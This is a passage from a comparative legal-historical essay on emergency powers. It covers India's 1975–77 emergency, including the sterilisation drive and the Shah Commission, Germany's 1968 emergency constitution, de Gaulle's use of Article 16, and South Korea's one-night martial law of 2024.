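| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |

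In the first year India exceeded its target of 2,485,000 sterilisations by about 6 per cent. In the second, the target was much higher, and India carried out almost twice that number. Delhi performed nearly five times its target and Haryana more than four times, while Kerala fell short.

Pressure from the centre is part of the explanation. The commission found that Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's younger son, who held no government office, had a role in the forced sterilisations and the demolitions in Delhi. In *The Emergency and politics of the body*, Aiyar (2025) links the emphasis on sterilisation to his growing influence. She reports more than 1.7 million operations in September 1976 alone, about as many as in an average year over the previous decade. Sterilisations in 1976–77 exceeded that yearly average by roughly 6.4 million.

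These totals do not show how many people the state coerced. The member of parliament who put the question in 2025 asked whether official records distinguished voluntary from forced operations, and the ministry gave only the totals. The commission received complaints of 548 sterilisations of unmarried people and 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. These figures count only reported cases, so the true numbers could be higher, and the commission may not have established the cause of every death.

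The government could set family planning targets without Article 352, but the emergency kept people who might have stopped the sterilisation campaign from doing so. Newspapers could not report freely on the camps, many opposition politicians were in jail, and citizens could not go to court to enforce their right to life and liberty.

Bhatt describes slum clearances in which bulldozers demolished homes whose residents had no chance to contest the decision. At Turkman Gate in old Delhi, police fired on people protesting against the demolition of their houses. The commission's second report covers the incident, according to a library catalogue at JGU, an Indian university.

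### How the Shah Commission worked

The new government appointed Shah on 28 May 1977 to investigate "excesses, malpractices and misdeeds" during the emergency and the days just before it. Justice Chawla of the Delhi High Court gave the fullest account of Shah's methods in a judgment on Gandhi's attempt to stop two prosecutions arising from the inquiry. The commission invited complaints from the public in June 1977 and had received more than 48,000 by its first hearing in September.

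Shah started with cases in which the central government's own files already suggested misuse of power, rather than with these complaints, and invited officials to explain them. If a matter then seemed to need further investigation, the commission took evidence on affidavit or under oath and allowed cross-examination. It decided the facts on the balance of probability and could not convict anyone.

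This was a sensible way to investigate orders given in Delhi, because the files existed and the officials could be questioned. It was less suitable for events in distant districts, where the commission depended on state governments and their agencies. The effects show in the sterilisation figures, which several large states rounded to the nearest thousand and which stop at the end of February 1977 for Karnataka. The years in the table run from April to March, so the first includes almost three months before the proclamation, which slightly inflates the factsheet's total of 10.7 million sterilisations "during the Emergency". The factsheet gives 2.642 million for 1975–76, but the ministry's state figures add up to 2,624,755, so someone probably transposed two digits.

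Gandhi disputed the whole procedure. When she was summoned on 11 and 19 January 1978, she refused to take the oath or answer questions, and Shah ordered her prosecution both times. Pranab Mukherjee, one of her former ministers, was prosecuted on the same charges. The legal argument was about when a person under investigation gained the right to be heard in full and to cross-examine witnesses. Gandhi's side of the argument had some merit, because the commission had adopted its procedure without hearing anyone on it. Its first letter to Mukherjee had also asked him to "assist" with a case without enclosing a copy of any complaint.

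Her refusal weakened the findings on her motives, which rest on documents and the testimony of others, some of whom had reason to blame her for decisions they had carried out. The commission recorded its hearings on 234 tapes, but Chawla found parts of the transcripts almost unintelligible, and officials never certified their accuracy.

Shah delivered his reports in March, April and August 1978. Parliament created special courts for emergency cases in May 1979, but the government fell in July and Gandhi returned to power in January 1980. The courts never held a trial. Her government then withdrew the published report from circulation, as NZPA-Reuter's *Anti-Gandhi report withdrawn by Govt* reported in March 1980. Copies survived, and Era Sezhiyan, a former member of parliament, later republished the text. For years, readers often had to rely on summaries, and even the Indian government's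 2025 factsheet contains mistakes.

### Was there a grave emergency?

The proclamation's only stated ground was "internal disturbance". In a press note, the government accused Narayan and others of inciting the police and the armed forces to disobey orders. Bhatt lists the other official reasons: a student movement against corruption in Gujarat, George Fernandes's plans for a national rail strike, Narayan's campaign in Bihar, the assassination of the railway minister, L. N. Mishra, and an alleged threat to the life of the chief justice.

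The most serious of these was Narayan's appeal to the police and army to refuse illegal orders. This was not a call to mutiny, but it is dangerous for a politician to ask soldiers to judge the legality of their orders while he is campaigning to remove the prime minister. The government could reasonably have prosecuted him or banned particular meetings. But a speech alone was not a grave emergency, and *Judgment on Emergency*, the Girilal Jain Archive's editorial on the commission's findings, observed that neither Gandhi nor her supporters had produced any evidence of disorder too great for normal methods.

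The other reasons were weaker. The rail strike had ended in May 1974, and Mishra had been dead for almost six months. The government also blamed economic disorder, but that was not a ground for an emergency under Article 352. In 1949 Brajeshwar Prasad had urged the Constituent Assembly to add "economic crisis or subversive movement" to the grounds, but he never formally moved the amendment and the words were not added.

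Gandhi acted the day after the Supreme Court refused her an unconditional stay of the Allahabad judgment, but the timing alone is weak evidence that she acted to stay in office. The opposition's campaign was also a response to that judgment, so a government that honestly feared disorder might have acted at the same time. Her failure to consult the home secretary, the senior official responsible for public order, is better evidence, because a prime minister worried about disorder would surely have done so. She also already had emergency powers, since the proclamation made during the 1971 war with Pakistan was still in force.

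Shah concluded that Gandhi had acted in "a desperate endeavour to save herself" from the "legitimate compulsion of a judicial verdict". The evidence supports him, even without her testimony. Her government's later conduct also counts against the official justification, since nothing Narayan had said to the army could explain the sterilisation drive or the merger of the news agencies. Her use of Article 352 was a far graver abuse than de Gaulle's prolonged use of Article 16, in both purpose and extent.

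It is harder to say whether Gandhi broke Article 352 itself. India had seen strikes, mass protests and the murder of a minister, which a government could reasonably call internal disturbance. The article required only that the president be satisfied that these amounted to a grave threat. K. T. Shah had objected in 1949 that "disturbance" was vague and that the executive could proclaim an emergency merely because it feared danger.

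## What did West Germany write into its constitution in 1968, and what does its non-use show?

Unlike India's constitution, West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 originally had no general emergency clause. After Weimar's experience with Article 48, the drafters deliberately gave the executive no power to issue emergency decrees or suspend basic rights.

The Basic Law's drafters relied on narrower defences. The Constitutional Court could ban parties that tried to abolish the democratic order, and Article 81 covered the kind of deadlock that had led Brüning to govern by decree in 1930. If a chancellor lost a vote of confidence and the Bundestag, the elected house, then rejected an urgent bill, the bill could still become law with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states. A chancellor may use this procedure for only six months and may not use it to amend or suspend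 the Basic Law.

### Ten years of drafts

One reason to add emergency powers was that the wartime Allies still held some of their own. Under a 1955 convention, the United States, Britain and France kept certain rights to protect their troops in West Germany. These rights would lapse once German authorities had similar powers, including, in the clause Starski quotes, "the ability to deal with a serious disturbance of public security and order". An emergency constitution would therefore give West Germany fuller sovereignty.

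The Christian Democrat Carl Otto Lenz presented the amendment to the Bundestag in May 1968 on behalf of its judiciary committee. He said in his speech, *In Support of the Emergency Laws* (1968), that the three Allied powers could still assume "supreme governmental authority" in the country. This was a broad reading of a clause about the security of troops, although an Allied government facing a general uprising might have read it the same way. His better argument was that governments would prepare for emergencies whether or not the amendment passed. Without it, a chancellor might rely on his oath to protect the people from harm, and nobody would know in advance what he thought the oath allowed.

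Fritz Bauer, the attorney general of Hesse and a prominent critic, saw the Allied rights as harmless and even useful, because they committed the Allies to West Germany. He also doubted that the written rules would restrain anyone, since he found the government's draft so elastic that it was little better than no rules. Wojak's *Imminent danger!* reprints his essay and dates its publication to 1968. But Bauer writes that fourteen years have passed since the Basic Law came into force, so he seems to have written most of it in about 1963, and his criticisms apply to an earlier draft than the one that became law.

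Interior ministers had been sending drafts to the Bundestag since 1960. An amendment needed the support of two thirds of the members, so the Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) could not pass one without the Social Democrats (SPD). An attempt in the mid-1960s failed because the SPD thought it left several questions open. From March 1966 a cross-party commission of twelve settled most of these, and later that year the CDU/CSU and the SPD formed a "Grand Coalition". This left the liberal FDP, with 50 seats, as the only opposition party. It had supported the previous attempt but now introduced its own bill, which was closer to the protesters' position than to the party's earlier one.

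### Strikes, students and the vote

The trade unions feared that governments would use emergency powers to break strikes, and some supporters of the laws gave them reason to. Bauer quotes Professor Michael Freund, who wrote that a perfectly legitimate miners' strike could "murder a state". An interior ministry employee had secretly photographed draft decrees for use in a crisis. According to press reports Bauer cites, one would have let the police detain people whose past behaviour suggested they would commit treason. This was preventive detention, which India's government later used against tens of thousands of people.

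Students went on hunger strike against the laws. The political scientist Jürgen Seifert, who belonged to the Socialist German Student Union, called them an "authorisation law with a time fuse", a phrase that recalls the Enabling Act of 1933. The protesters were divided. According to Wojak, the metalworkers' union would accept Seifert's book against the laws only if it did not name him as author, and Bauer's foreword settled the dispute.

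*Die Große Koalition setzt die Notstandsverfassung durch*, published in May 1968 by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, accused the coalition of rushing the third reading and combining it with votes on several ordinary emergency laws. Lenz replied that the committees had held 45 hours of public hearings, with 42 statements from supporters and opponents, and that the judiciary committee had then met fifteen times. Both had a point, because the public had debated the idea for almost ten years, but the committee finished most of its work on the final text only in early April, about eight weeks before the vote.

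The unions won a sentence in Article 9, which protects freedom of association. The sentence forbids the authorities to use certain emergency measures, including deploying soldiers and police from other Länder, against industrial disputes over working and economic conditions. Lenz described this as writing existing labour law into the constitution. The sentence protects a strike over pay, but it would not obviously protect a general strike against a government, such as the one that helped defeat the Kapp Putsch, a right-wing coup attempt, in 1920.

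The 1968 amendment added a right to resist to Article 20, which now lets all Germans resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order "if no other remedy is available". Its practical value is doubtful, because there is usually another remedy while the courts still work, and once they have stopped working, no judge is left to acquit someone who resisted and failed.

The coalition did not give way on surveillance. The Bundestag's *177. Sitzung* (1968), the record of the sitting on 29 May, lists a companion bill to restrict the secrecy of letters, post and telecommunications. According to the school publisher Klett, the corresponding change to the Basic Law allows such restrictions to protect the "free democratic basic order". The authorities have been able to use this part of the package without a declared emergency from the start.

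On 30 May 1968 the Bundestag passed the amendment by 384 votes to 100, with one abstention. dpa Picture-Alliance's *German Parliament passes the emergency laws* lists the opponents as 53 Social Democrats, 46 FDP members and one CSU member. The amendment received 53 more votes than it needed. The SPD rebels had at first numbered more than a hundred, so the concessions and party discipline probably won over about half of them. If a hundred Social Democrats had voted no, the amendment would have cleared the required majority by only about six votes.

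### Four kinds of crisis

Weimar's Article 48 dealt with every threat to public safety and order in a few sentences. The 1968 amendment, which by Klett's count changed 28 articles, created separate powers for different kinds of crisis, with separate rules for ending those powers.

| Crisis | What the authorities may do | Who decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster (Article 35) | Bring in police from other Länder, the federal border police and soldiers | The Land affected, or the federal government if the danger extends beyond one Land | The Bundesrat, for federal measures |
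| Internal danger (Articles 91 and 87a) | Put Land police under federal orders; use soldiers against organised armed insurgents if the police cannot cope | The federal government, if the Land is unwilling or unable to act | The Bundesrat; for soldiers, also the Bundestag |
| State of tension (Article 80a) | Apply laws on defence and civil protection that parliament passed in advance | The Bundestag, by two thirds of the votes cast | The Bundestag |
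| State of defence (Articles 115a to 115l) | Centralise power, speed up legislation and, if necessary, replace parliament with a committee | The Bundestag, by two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of its members, with the Bundesrat's consent | The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent |

The articles on internal danger apply only when the threat is to the existence or the free democratic basic order of the federation or a Land. Even then, as Starski explains, the constitution provides no special way of making laws. The main change is in who commands the police, and the only basic right the authorities may restrict further is freedom of movement. These articles would not have let a German government facing the Indian protests of 1975 censor newspapers or stop prisoners from going to court.

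The Basic Law does not define the state of tension, but most scholars treat it as the stage before a state of defence, when an armed attack on Germany has become probable. Its main effect is to activate laws that parliament has passed in advance. One of these, the economic precautionary law, allows the government to regulate almost any part of commerce by decree, though only when the market fails and with as little disruption as possible. Similar laws cover transport and labour.

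Parliament can thus debate such powers without time pressure, but activating them does not always require the two-thirds vote. The Bundestag can approve the use of particular laws, in most cases by an ordinary majority. The federal government can also apply them by approving a decision of an international body under an alliance treaty, which in practice means NATO. A majority of all members of the Bundestag can then have the measures withdrawn, but it has to act to end them, as the Reichstag had to under Article 48.

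### The state of defence

A state of defence requires an armed attack on German territory or the imminent threat of one. The federal government must apply for it, and the Bundestag must approve it by a two-thirds majority before it begins, whereas the French and Indian parliaments had no vote in advance. The two-thirds rule seriously constrains a government only when the opposition has enough seats to block the vote. In 1968 the Grand Coalition held about nine tenths of the Bundestag and could have met the requirement without opposition votes. The present coalition of the same parties has little more than half the seats, so it would need votes from the opposition.

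Once the state of defence is in force, command of the armed forces passes to the chancellor. The federation may legislate on matters that normally belong to the Länder and may give their governments instructions. The government can send urgent bills to both houses simultaneously for a joint debate. Starski notes that the houses could act at much the same speed under their ordinary rules, so the real effect is to let the government insist on that speed.

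The biggest difference from Weimar and France is that the German government can issue decrees only under laws passed by parliament or the committee that replaces it, while de Gaulle could make law himself. The restrictions on basic rights are also few and specific. A law may lower the initial compensation for expropriated property and let the authorities hold someone for up to four days if no judge can act within the normal limit, the end of the day after the arrest. De Gaulle raised police custody to fifteen days. The Basic Law also allows the state to direct people into certain jobs, but Lenz could truthfully tell the Bundestag that freedom of opinion, the press, assembly and association remained untouched.

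During a state of defence, nobody may impair the position or work of the Constitutional Court or dissolve the Bundestag. If the Bundestag's term is due to end during the emergency, it continues until six months after the emergency is over. The president's term is extended in the same way, until nine months after. These extensions avoid a wartime election, but they also give members who expect to lose their seats a reason to prolong the emergency.

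The Basic Law sets no date for a state of defence to lapse, but it requires the authorities to end it "without delay" once the conditions for it no longer exist. The Bundestag can do this by an ordinary majority with the Bundesrat's consent, so ending the emergency takes fewer votes than starting it. The Bundesrat can also force the Bundestag to decide whether to end it. These checks are stronger than those in France, where parliament could not end de Gaulle's emergency, but a majority that insisted the threat continued could still prolong the state of defence.

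### The Joint Committee

The drafters also provided for a war in which parliament could not meet. They created the Joint Committee, a small emergency parliament of 48 members whom the two houses choose in peacetime. According to the Bundestag's *Joint Committee*, the Bundestag supplies two thirds of the members, in proportion to the strength of its parties, and none of these may belong to the government. Each of the 16 Länder sends one member of the Bundesrat. The committee was smaller before reunification, when there were fewer Länder. According to the Bundesrat, its members on the committee are not bound by instructions, though in the Bundesrat itself they vote as their governments decide.

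The committee can take over only if the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum. The committee decides this itself, by two thirds of the votes cast and at least 25 votes. It then has the powers of both houses. It can elect a new chancellor and, if no state of defence is in force, declare one.

The Joint Committee may not amend, repeal or suspend any part of the Basic Law, transfer sovereign powers to the European Union or another international body, or redraw the boundaries of the Länder. It may change the law on the Constitutional Court only if the court agrees that the change is necessary for the court to keep functioning. The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can repeal the committee's laws at any time, and all of them lapse no later than six months after the state of defence ends. Emergency laws suspend the laws they conflict with, which apply again once the emergency laws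 end.

These limits would have blocked an Enabling Act like Hitler's. A committee of 48 would be easier to intimidate than a full parliament, but it has no legal power to abolish the constitution.

### An attack on Berlin

Suppose that missiles hit Berlin at 3 a.m., destroying the parliament buildings and closing the railways and airports, so that no federal body can meet. Under Article 115a, the state of defence then counts as declared from 3 a.m., and the chancellor has command of the armed forces from that time. The president announces the starting time as soon as he can. If the federal government cannot act and the danger is urgent, Land governments may temporarily use some of its emergency powers in their own areas, but it can overrule them later.

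Suppose that, during a war, 39 members of the Joint Committee reach Bonn. They vote by 30 to 9 that the Bundestag cannot meet, exceeding the 26 votes needed for a two-thirds majority. They pass one law to ration fuel and another to allow four days' custody where no judge is available. A member then proposes suspending freedom of the press until the war ends. The committee has no power to do this, and if it tried, a newspaper could take the matter to the Constitutional Court.

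By 20 March, 420 of the Bundestag's 630 members have assembled, so the committee's authority ends. With the Bundesrat's consent, the Bundestag repeals the custody law but keeps the rationing. The fighting stops in May and no new attack threatens. On 1 June the Bundestag votes 215 to 205 to end the state of defence, and the Bundesrat agrees. The rationing law lapses no later than 1 December. If the Bundestag's term was due to expire in April, it ends on 1 December instead.

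The procedure is at its weakest on 3 March, because the committee itself judges whether the condition for activating it has been met. If it wrongly claimed that the Bundestag could not meet, members could disprove the claim by meeting, provided that the police and army let them into the building. Freund had made the same point more bluntly, writing that a legal ban would not stop soldiers who had been ordered to fire on a meeting.

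The jurist Konrad Hesse, whom Starski cites, wrote in 1968 that the emergency rules were too complicated and too narrow to use effectively in a crisis. Another jurist, Klaus Stern, argued in a 1980 treatise that no constitution can foresee every emergency, so the executive must have unwritten powers when the written ones are insufficient. Bauer had predicted that such ideas would return if the drafters made the clause harmless. Starski rejects Stern's view because it would make the detailed rules pointless, and reports that neither courts nor scholars have accepted it.

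### Why nobody has used it

The Bundestag has never declared a state of tension or a state of defence. The less drastic parts of the 1968 text have had some use, as when soldiers helped to reinforce dykes along the Elbe during the floods of 2002. But the rules on the two-thirds majority, the Joint Committee and the end of a state of defence remain untested.

The simplest explanation for the non-use is that nobody attacked the country. A clause with the same trigger but only a simple majority and no Joint Committee would probably also have gone unused since 1968. Non-use is therefore almost worthless as evidence of how well the procedures would work, which only an attack or a serious threat of one would test.

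The wording of the trigger may still deserve some credit. India's Article 352 also covered internal disturbance, so Gandhi could use it in peacetime. In Germany, peace kept the clause out of use partly because its drafters had limited it to armed attack, so the absence of war and good design are not entirely separate explanations. Showing that the design itself restrained anyone would require evidence of a government that wanted to declare a state of defence or tension but gave up because the conditions were not met or it lacked the votes. Cabinet minutes, memoirs or a failed motion could provide this evidence, though ministers who know they cannot win a vote may never discuss holding one.

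German governments may also not have needed the clause because ordinary laws gave them what they wanted. Starski reports that parliament has responded to terrorism with ordinary statutes, and that some scholars think this blurs the line between normal and exceptional times. The obvious cases to examine are the contact ban of 1977, which isolated imprisoned terrorists, and the pandemic laws. If such laws gave the executive powers that the emergency clause would have withheld or allowed only with a two-thirds vote, the strict clause did little to restrain the government.

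Even that would not prove that the strictness drove governments to ordinary law. De Gaulle had a far looser clause available in April 1961 and still turned to an ordinary statute first. Governments may prefer statutes because they are familiar and need only an ordinary majority. To tell, one would have to compare how often countries with strict and lax clauses turn to ordinary law in similar crises.

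Recent Russian pressure on Germany is a better test than the decades of peace, since it comes from a foreign power and falls somewhere between peace and war. The Bundestag's *Aussprache über die Gefahr von Spionage, Sabotage und hybriden Angriffen* (2026) summarises a debate of 15 October 2026 on espionage, sabotage and "hybrid" attacks (hostile acts short of open war). Ten days earlier, the head of the foreign intelligence service had said that Russia was testing Germany "every day". The governing parties responded with a new law on the federal police and a reform of the intelligence services, which the far-right AfD attacked as constitutionally risky.

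In principle, the Bundestag could respond to such attacks by declaring a state of tension, but on the prevailing view it would first have to think an armed attack probable. Starski notes that some scholars want to separate the concept from conflict between states. This would make the clause more useful against sabotage, but it would also let a majority activate the economic and labour laws over a much vaguer danger. The coalition's choice of ordinary legislation fits the view that governments do not need the clause, but it would also make sense if ministers did not expect an attack.

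## Did parliaments check the executive?

Germany provides no example of how a parliament behaves in an emergency, because the Bundestag has never had to vote on a state of defence. The French and Indian parliaments both sat during their countries' emergencies, but neither parliament ended the emergency. By comparison, South Korea's National Assembly ended one within hours in December 2024.

### France: the right without the risk

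Under de Gaulle's message of 25 April 1961, Parliament kept its normal role except over his emergency measures. This lasted until the spring session ended in July, after which Parliament could meet only because Article 16 let it do so without a summons. The presidents of the two houses called the Senate to meet on 5 September and the National Assembly on 12 September to discuss farming.

On 31 August, de Gaulle accepted in a letter to his prime minister, Michel Debré, that the "strict letter" of the constitution allowed these meetings. Members could talk about agriculture and ministers could listen, but he would treat any legislative result as unconstitutional. He argued that parliament had fixed sessions for making laws and that the president could convene extra ones by decree. If the country were in immediate danger, he and the government would take the initiative. He therefore approved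 the government's decision to take no part in legislation until the autumn session, which would open three weeks after the Assembly was due to meet.

Article 16 does not limit what Parliament may do when it meets, but Chevallier defends the ban on legislating on the ground that Parliament was sitting only to oversee the executive. This makes the next step harder to justify, because the Assembly's strongest means of oversight is to dismiss the government. Under Article 49, a majority of all its members can do so by passing a motion of censure.

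On 12 September, 72 deputies tabled such a motion. The Assembly's bureau, its governing committee, said it had no power to decide whether the motion was admissible and left the question to the Assembly's president, the Gaullist Jacques Chaban-Delmas. He had doubts, according to *Revue de droit bilingue* (2022), and asked the Constitutional Council. On 14 September the Council declined to answer, so he had to decide alone.

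Chaban-Delmas asked whether the Assembly could still censure the government while Article 16 was in force. He was concerned that censure and dissolution normally balance each other, since an Assembly that brings down a government risks being dissolved by the president and facing an early election. Article 16 forbids dissolution while it is in force, so in September 1961 deputies could apparently have overthrown a government without having to face the voters. A year later, when dissolution was possible again, they did face them. Time's *The Fall of Parliament* describes the all-night debate in which deputies censured the government of Georges Pompidou, Debré's successor. De Gaulle then dissolved the Assembly, and his supporters won the election.

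In his ruling of 19 September he answered in four steps.

1. No text laid down how the government and Parliament should deal with each other under Article 16. Article 5 made the president responsible for the regular working of the institutions, so he could set the rules.
2. De Gaulle had done so in his message of 25 April and his letter of 31 August. Read together, they meant that the usual relations applied during normal sessions, but that Parliament could not legislate outside them.
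3. Outside normal sessions, the government therefore lost its right under Article 49(3) to stake its survival on a bill, which then passes unless the Assembly votes for censure.
4. To preserve the balance of powers, the Assembly had to lose its own right to move a censure motion during the same period.

Chaban-Delmas began with the ban on dissolution but based his ruling on Article 49(3), and neither ground is convincing. The Assembly could not be dissolved from April to July either, yet his reasoning implies that it could have censured the government then, so the ban on dissolution does not explain why censure would be unfair only in September.

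Chevallier noticed this. He supports the ban on censure outside normal sessions but has the "strongest reservations" about the suggestion that the Assembly was free to censure the government during them. He argues that deputies could never censure the government over matters covered by Article 16, and that on other subjects the two sides would need a gentlemen's agreement to avoid deadlock. His position is more consistent, but it leaves the Assembly no power of censure over the emergency itself.

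The argument from Article 49(3) is even weaker. The government uses that procedure to force bills through, so losing it did not matter when Parliament could not pass bills anyway. Parliament could not pass them because de Gaulle had taken away its right to legislate, yet Chaban-Delmas treated this as a loss to the government for which the Assembly had to compensate.

Deputies also took some risk in voting for censure. De Gaulle could end the emergency at any time and would then regain the power to dissolve the Assembly, so a deputy who voted for censure in September might have been campaigning for his seat by November.

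Chevallier's best argument is that a government should not be easier to overthrow in a crisis than in normal times. He feared a return to the habits of the Fourth Republic (1946–1958), whose governments fell often. That would have been a serious worry during the putsch, but much less so in September, when the situation was calm enough for deputies to debate farming.

Even a successful motion would have removed only Debré and his ministers. De Gaulle would have remained president, with Article 16 still in force, and could have chosen another prime minister. Parliament could act against de Gaulle himself only by charging him with high treason before the High Court of Justice, whose members the two houses elected from their own ranks. Chevallier calls this the "supreme weapon", but it was too drastic a response to an emergency that had merely gone on too long.

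It is also doubtful that the motion would have passed. The Press' *Motion of Censure* (1961) reports that the Debré government survived its sixth censure motion that December. But by then the president could dissolve the Assembly again, so the vote does not settle how deputies would have voted in September.

Chevallier is certain that the unrest in Parliament influenced de Gaulle's decision to give up his emergency powers. He offers little proof, but the timing supports him. De Gaulle ended the emergency on 29 September, four days before the autumn session was due to open. On Chaban-Delmas's reasoning, deputies could have tabled another censure motion in that session, and de Gaulle could not have dissolved the Assembly while Article 16 remained in force. On 2 October he warned that if politics disrupted the work of government and Parliament, the people would have to make themselves heard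 "by the ways open to them", which presumably meant an election or a referendum.

Parliament may have shortened the emergency by a few weeks because it was about to sit in ordinary session. De Gaulle never said so, and he may equally have thought that the danger had faded, as he claimed. It therefore cannot be shown that Parliament's power of censure restrained him.

### India: 336 votes to 59

The Indian parliament, by contrast, had to confirm the emergency, and ministers moved the resolutions in both houses on 21 July 1975. According to a book excerpt in ThePrint, the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, approved the proclamation on 22 July and the Lok Sabha followed on 23 July.

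The official record, Lok Sabha's *Statutory Resolution re* (1975), gives the lower house vote as 336 to 59, and a footnote adds three votes in favour and two against. Indira Gandhi's Congress party had won 352 of the 518 elected seats in 1971, slightly more than two thirds, so it could pass the resolution without help. The Communist Party of India also supported the government. Most other opposition parties voted against the resolution.

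The 59 included Shibban Lal Saksena, who had wanted to delete Article 359 from the draft constitution in 1949, and Mohan Dharia, a Congress politician who had fallen out with the leadership.

The Lok Sabha debated the resolution for more than 14 hours, but the government was justifying a proclamation that had already been made. The excerpt in ThePrint describes a report on the "threat of grave internal disturbance" that the government used for this purpose. The government also gave the Lok Sabha a publication called *Why Emergency* on the day the debate opened.

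Jagjivan Ram, the agriculture minister, closed the debate. He defended detention without trial by arguing that people facing prosecution could continue their propaganda. This was a reason the government found detention convenient, but not evidence that the country's security depended on it.

### Members in jail

Some of the government's leading critics could not attend. Morarji Desai and A. B. Vajpayee, both members of the Lok Sabha, were in detention. Ram assured the House that Desai and Jayaprakash Narayan were in normal health.

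The government had also arrested two Congress members of parliament, Chandra Shekhar and Ram Dhan. Rajya Sabha's *Statutory Resolution Seeking Approval of the Proclamation of Emergency* (1975) records that their party colleague Krishan Kant protested in the upper house. He doubted that two left-wingers had joined a right-wing conspiracy overnight. He also pointed out that the police had made arrests under MISA before the proclamation, so the government already had the powers it needed to deal with a plot. The deputy chairman interrupted to tell him he had used 20 minutes, then allowed him a few more.

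Detention did not always keep members away. A. K. Gopalan, a leader of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), which opposed the emergency, had been detained under MISA on 9 July at a banned demonstration in Kerala. Two weeks later he was in the chamber, complaining that the police had beaten his associates. Ram said the Kerala government had denied it. Gopalan asked whether the denial came from the state's home minister, whom he accused of ordering the beatings, and Ram refused to add anything. Gopalan then voted against the resolution.

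The arrests did not decide the vote. By the Speaker's count, 395 members voted, which left about 120 who were in jail, absent or abstaining. If all of them had voted no, the government would still have won by about 336 to 180. But the arrests may have discouraged Congress members who disliked the emergency from speaking out, since they had seen two of their own colleagues go to jail. Kant's speech shows that dissent was still possible, but not how many others were afraid to speak.

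Censorship also reduced the value of the debate. On 20 July the chief censor issued instructions for reporting parliament. According to the opposition, All India Radio named the members who spoke on 22 July but covered only Ram's speech fairly fully. The government had also moved to suspend questions to ministers and all business introduced by ordinary members.

Five minutes after the vote on 23 July, Tridib Chaudhuri read out a protest on behalf of most of the opposition parties and led a walkout for the rest of the session. The Speaker replied only that the House printed its debates in full in its own records, which was true, but voters were not going to learn about the emergency from those records.

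The opposition had too few votes to stop the government, but its walkout left the government even freer. Its members might have done more good by staying to put their objections on record, as Kant did, but their presence would have helped the government present the session as normal.

### How the majority rewrote the constitution

After approving the proclamation, Parliament passed its first constitutional amendment of the emergency, the 38th, which stopped courts from reviewing such proclamations. The next amendment concerned Gandhi's own seat in parliament.

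Indira Gandhi's appeal against the Allahabad judgment was due before the Supreme Court on 11 August 1975. According to Bhatt, the government introduced the 39th Amendment in the Lok Sabha on 7 August, parliament passed it within three days, and the president signed it the day before the hearing.

The amendment added Article 329A, which took disputes over the election of the prime minister and the Speaker away from the courts. In future, only a body created by parliament could hear these disputes and those over the election of the president and vice-president. Existing cases would lapse, and Gandhi's election would stand despite the judgment against her. The amendment also added three election laws to the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes protected from challenge for violating fundamental rights. This made parliament's recent changes to election law harder to contest.

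The emergency was supposedly protecting public order, which did not depend on whether one judgment about a 1971 election campaign was upheld on appeal. A parliament acting as a check would have asked why the matter could not wait a day for the court.

The 42nd Amendment, which parliament passed late in 1976, was much broader. By then the Lok Sabha was sitting beyond the five-year term for which voters had elected it. The amendment had three main effects on the balance between parliament, the courts and the citizen:

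- It protected any law that pursued one of the constitution's "Directive Principles" (goals of social and economic policy that courts could not enforce) from challenge under the rights to equality, to the freedoms in Article 19 and to property. Previously only laws serving two of these principles had enjoyed such protection.
- It declared that there was no limit to parliament's power to amend the constitution and that no court could question an amendment. The aim was to undo a Supreme Court ruling of 1973, *Kesavananda Bharati*, that parliament could not destroy the constitution's basic structure.
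- It rearranged the courts' powers to review legislation, partly by reserving to the Supreme Court the question of whether central laws were constitutional.

Both amendments were ordinary constitutional amendments rather than emergency decrees. Parliament passed them by the usual procedure, which requires a majority of each house's total membership and two thirds of those voting. Congress already had the necessary majority in the Lok Sabha before the opposition was jailed, so the usual account, in which the jailings gave the government near-absolute control over legislation, as Bhatt argues, is slightly misleading. Congress had also quarrelled with the courts over the power to amend the constitution long before 1975. The emergency added censorship and fear, which made it much easier for a party to use its majority in this way.

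### South Korea: martial law for a night

Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's conservative president, declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. Opposition parties had won 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly that April, and Yoon accused his opponents there of being "anti-state" forces paralysing the government.

Under Article 77 of the constitution, the president may declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a comparable national emergency. He does not need the Assembly's approval but must notify it without delay. If a majority of all its members asks him to lift martial law, he must comply.

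That meant 151 votes, and the members had to reach the chamber to cast them. Soldiers and police surrounded the building, and the military's first decree banned the Assembly's activities. Members pushed past the cordon, and some, including the Speaker, climbed over the perimeter fence. Staff piled furniture against the doors to hold up soldiers who had broken in through the windows. At about 1 a.m., some two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, 190 members, including 18 from his own party, voted unanimously to end martial law, and his cabinet lifted it before dawn.

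The Assembly's power to revoke an emergency clearly worked, but the result also depended on people outside the chamber. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

The cabinet, by contrast, had not checked Yoon. The constitution required him to put the decision to a formal cabinet meeting. He summoned 11 members shortly before the broadcast, and several later testified that he had informed them of the decision without inviting discussion. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he called nine others too late or not at all. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*, the Supreme Court considered the meeting little more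 than a formality that could not have restrained him. Gandhi's ministers had also met only to hear of a decision already made, although in their case the president had signed the proclamation hours earlier.

### What followed for Yoon

The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December, when almost all the members of his party stayed away. Impeachment needs two thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes. A second motion a week later received 204, which suspended him from office until the Constitutional Court ruled.

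On 19 February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading a rebellion. On 9 July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for violating ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying and then destroying the proclamation, and using his security service to resist arrest.

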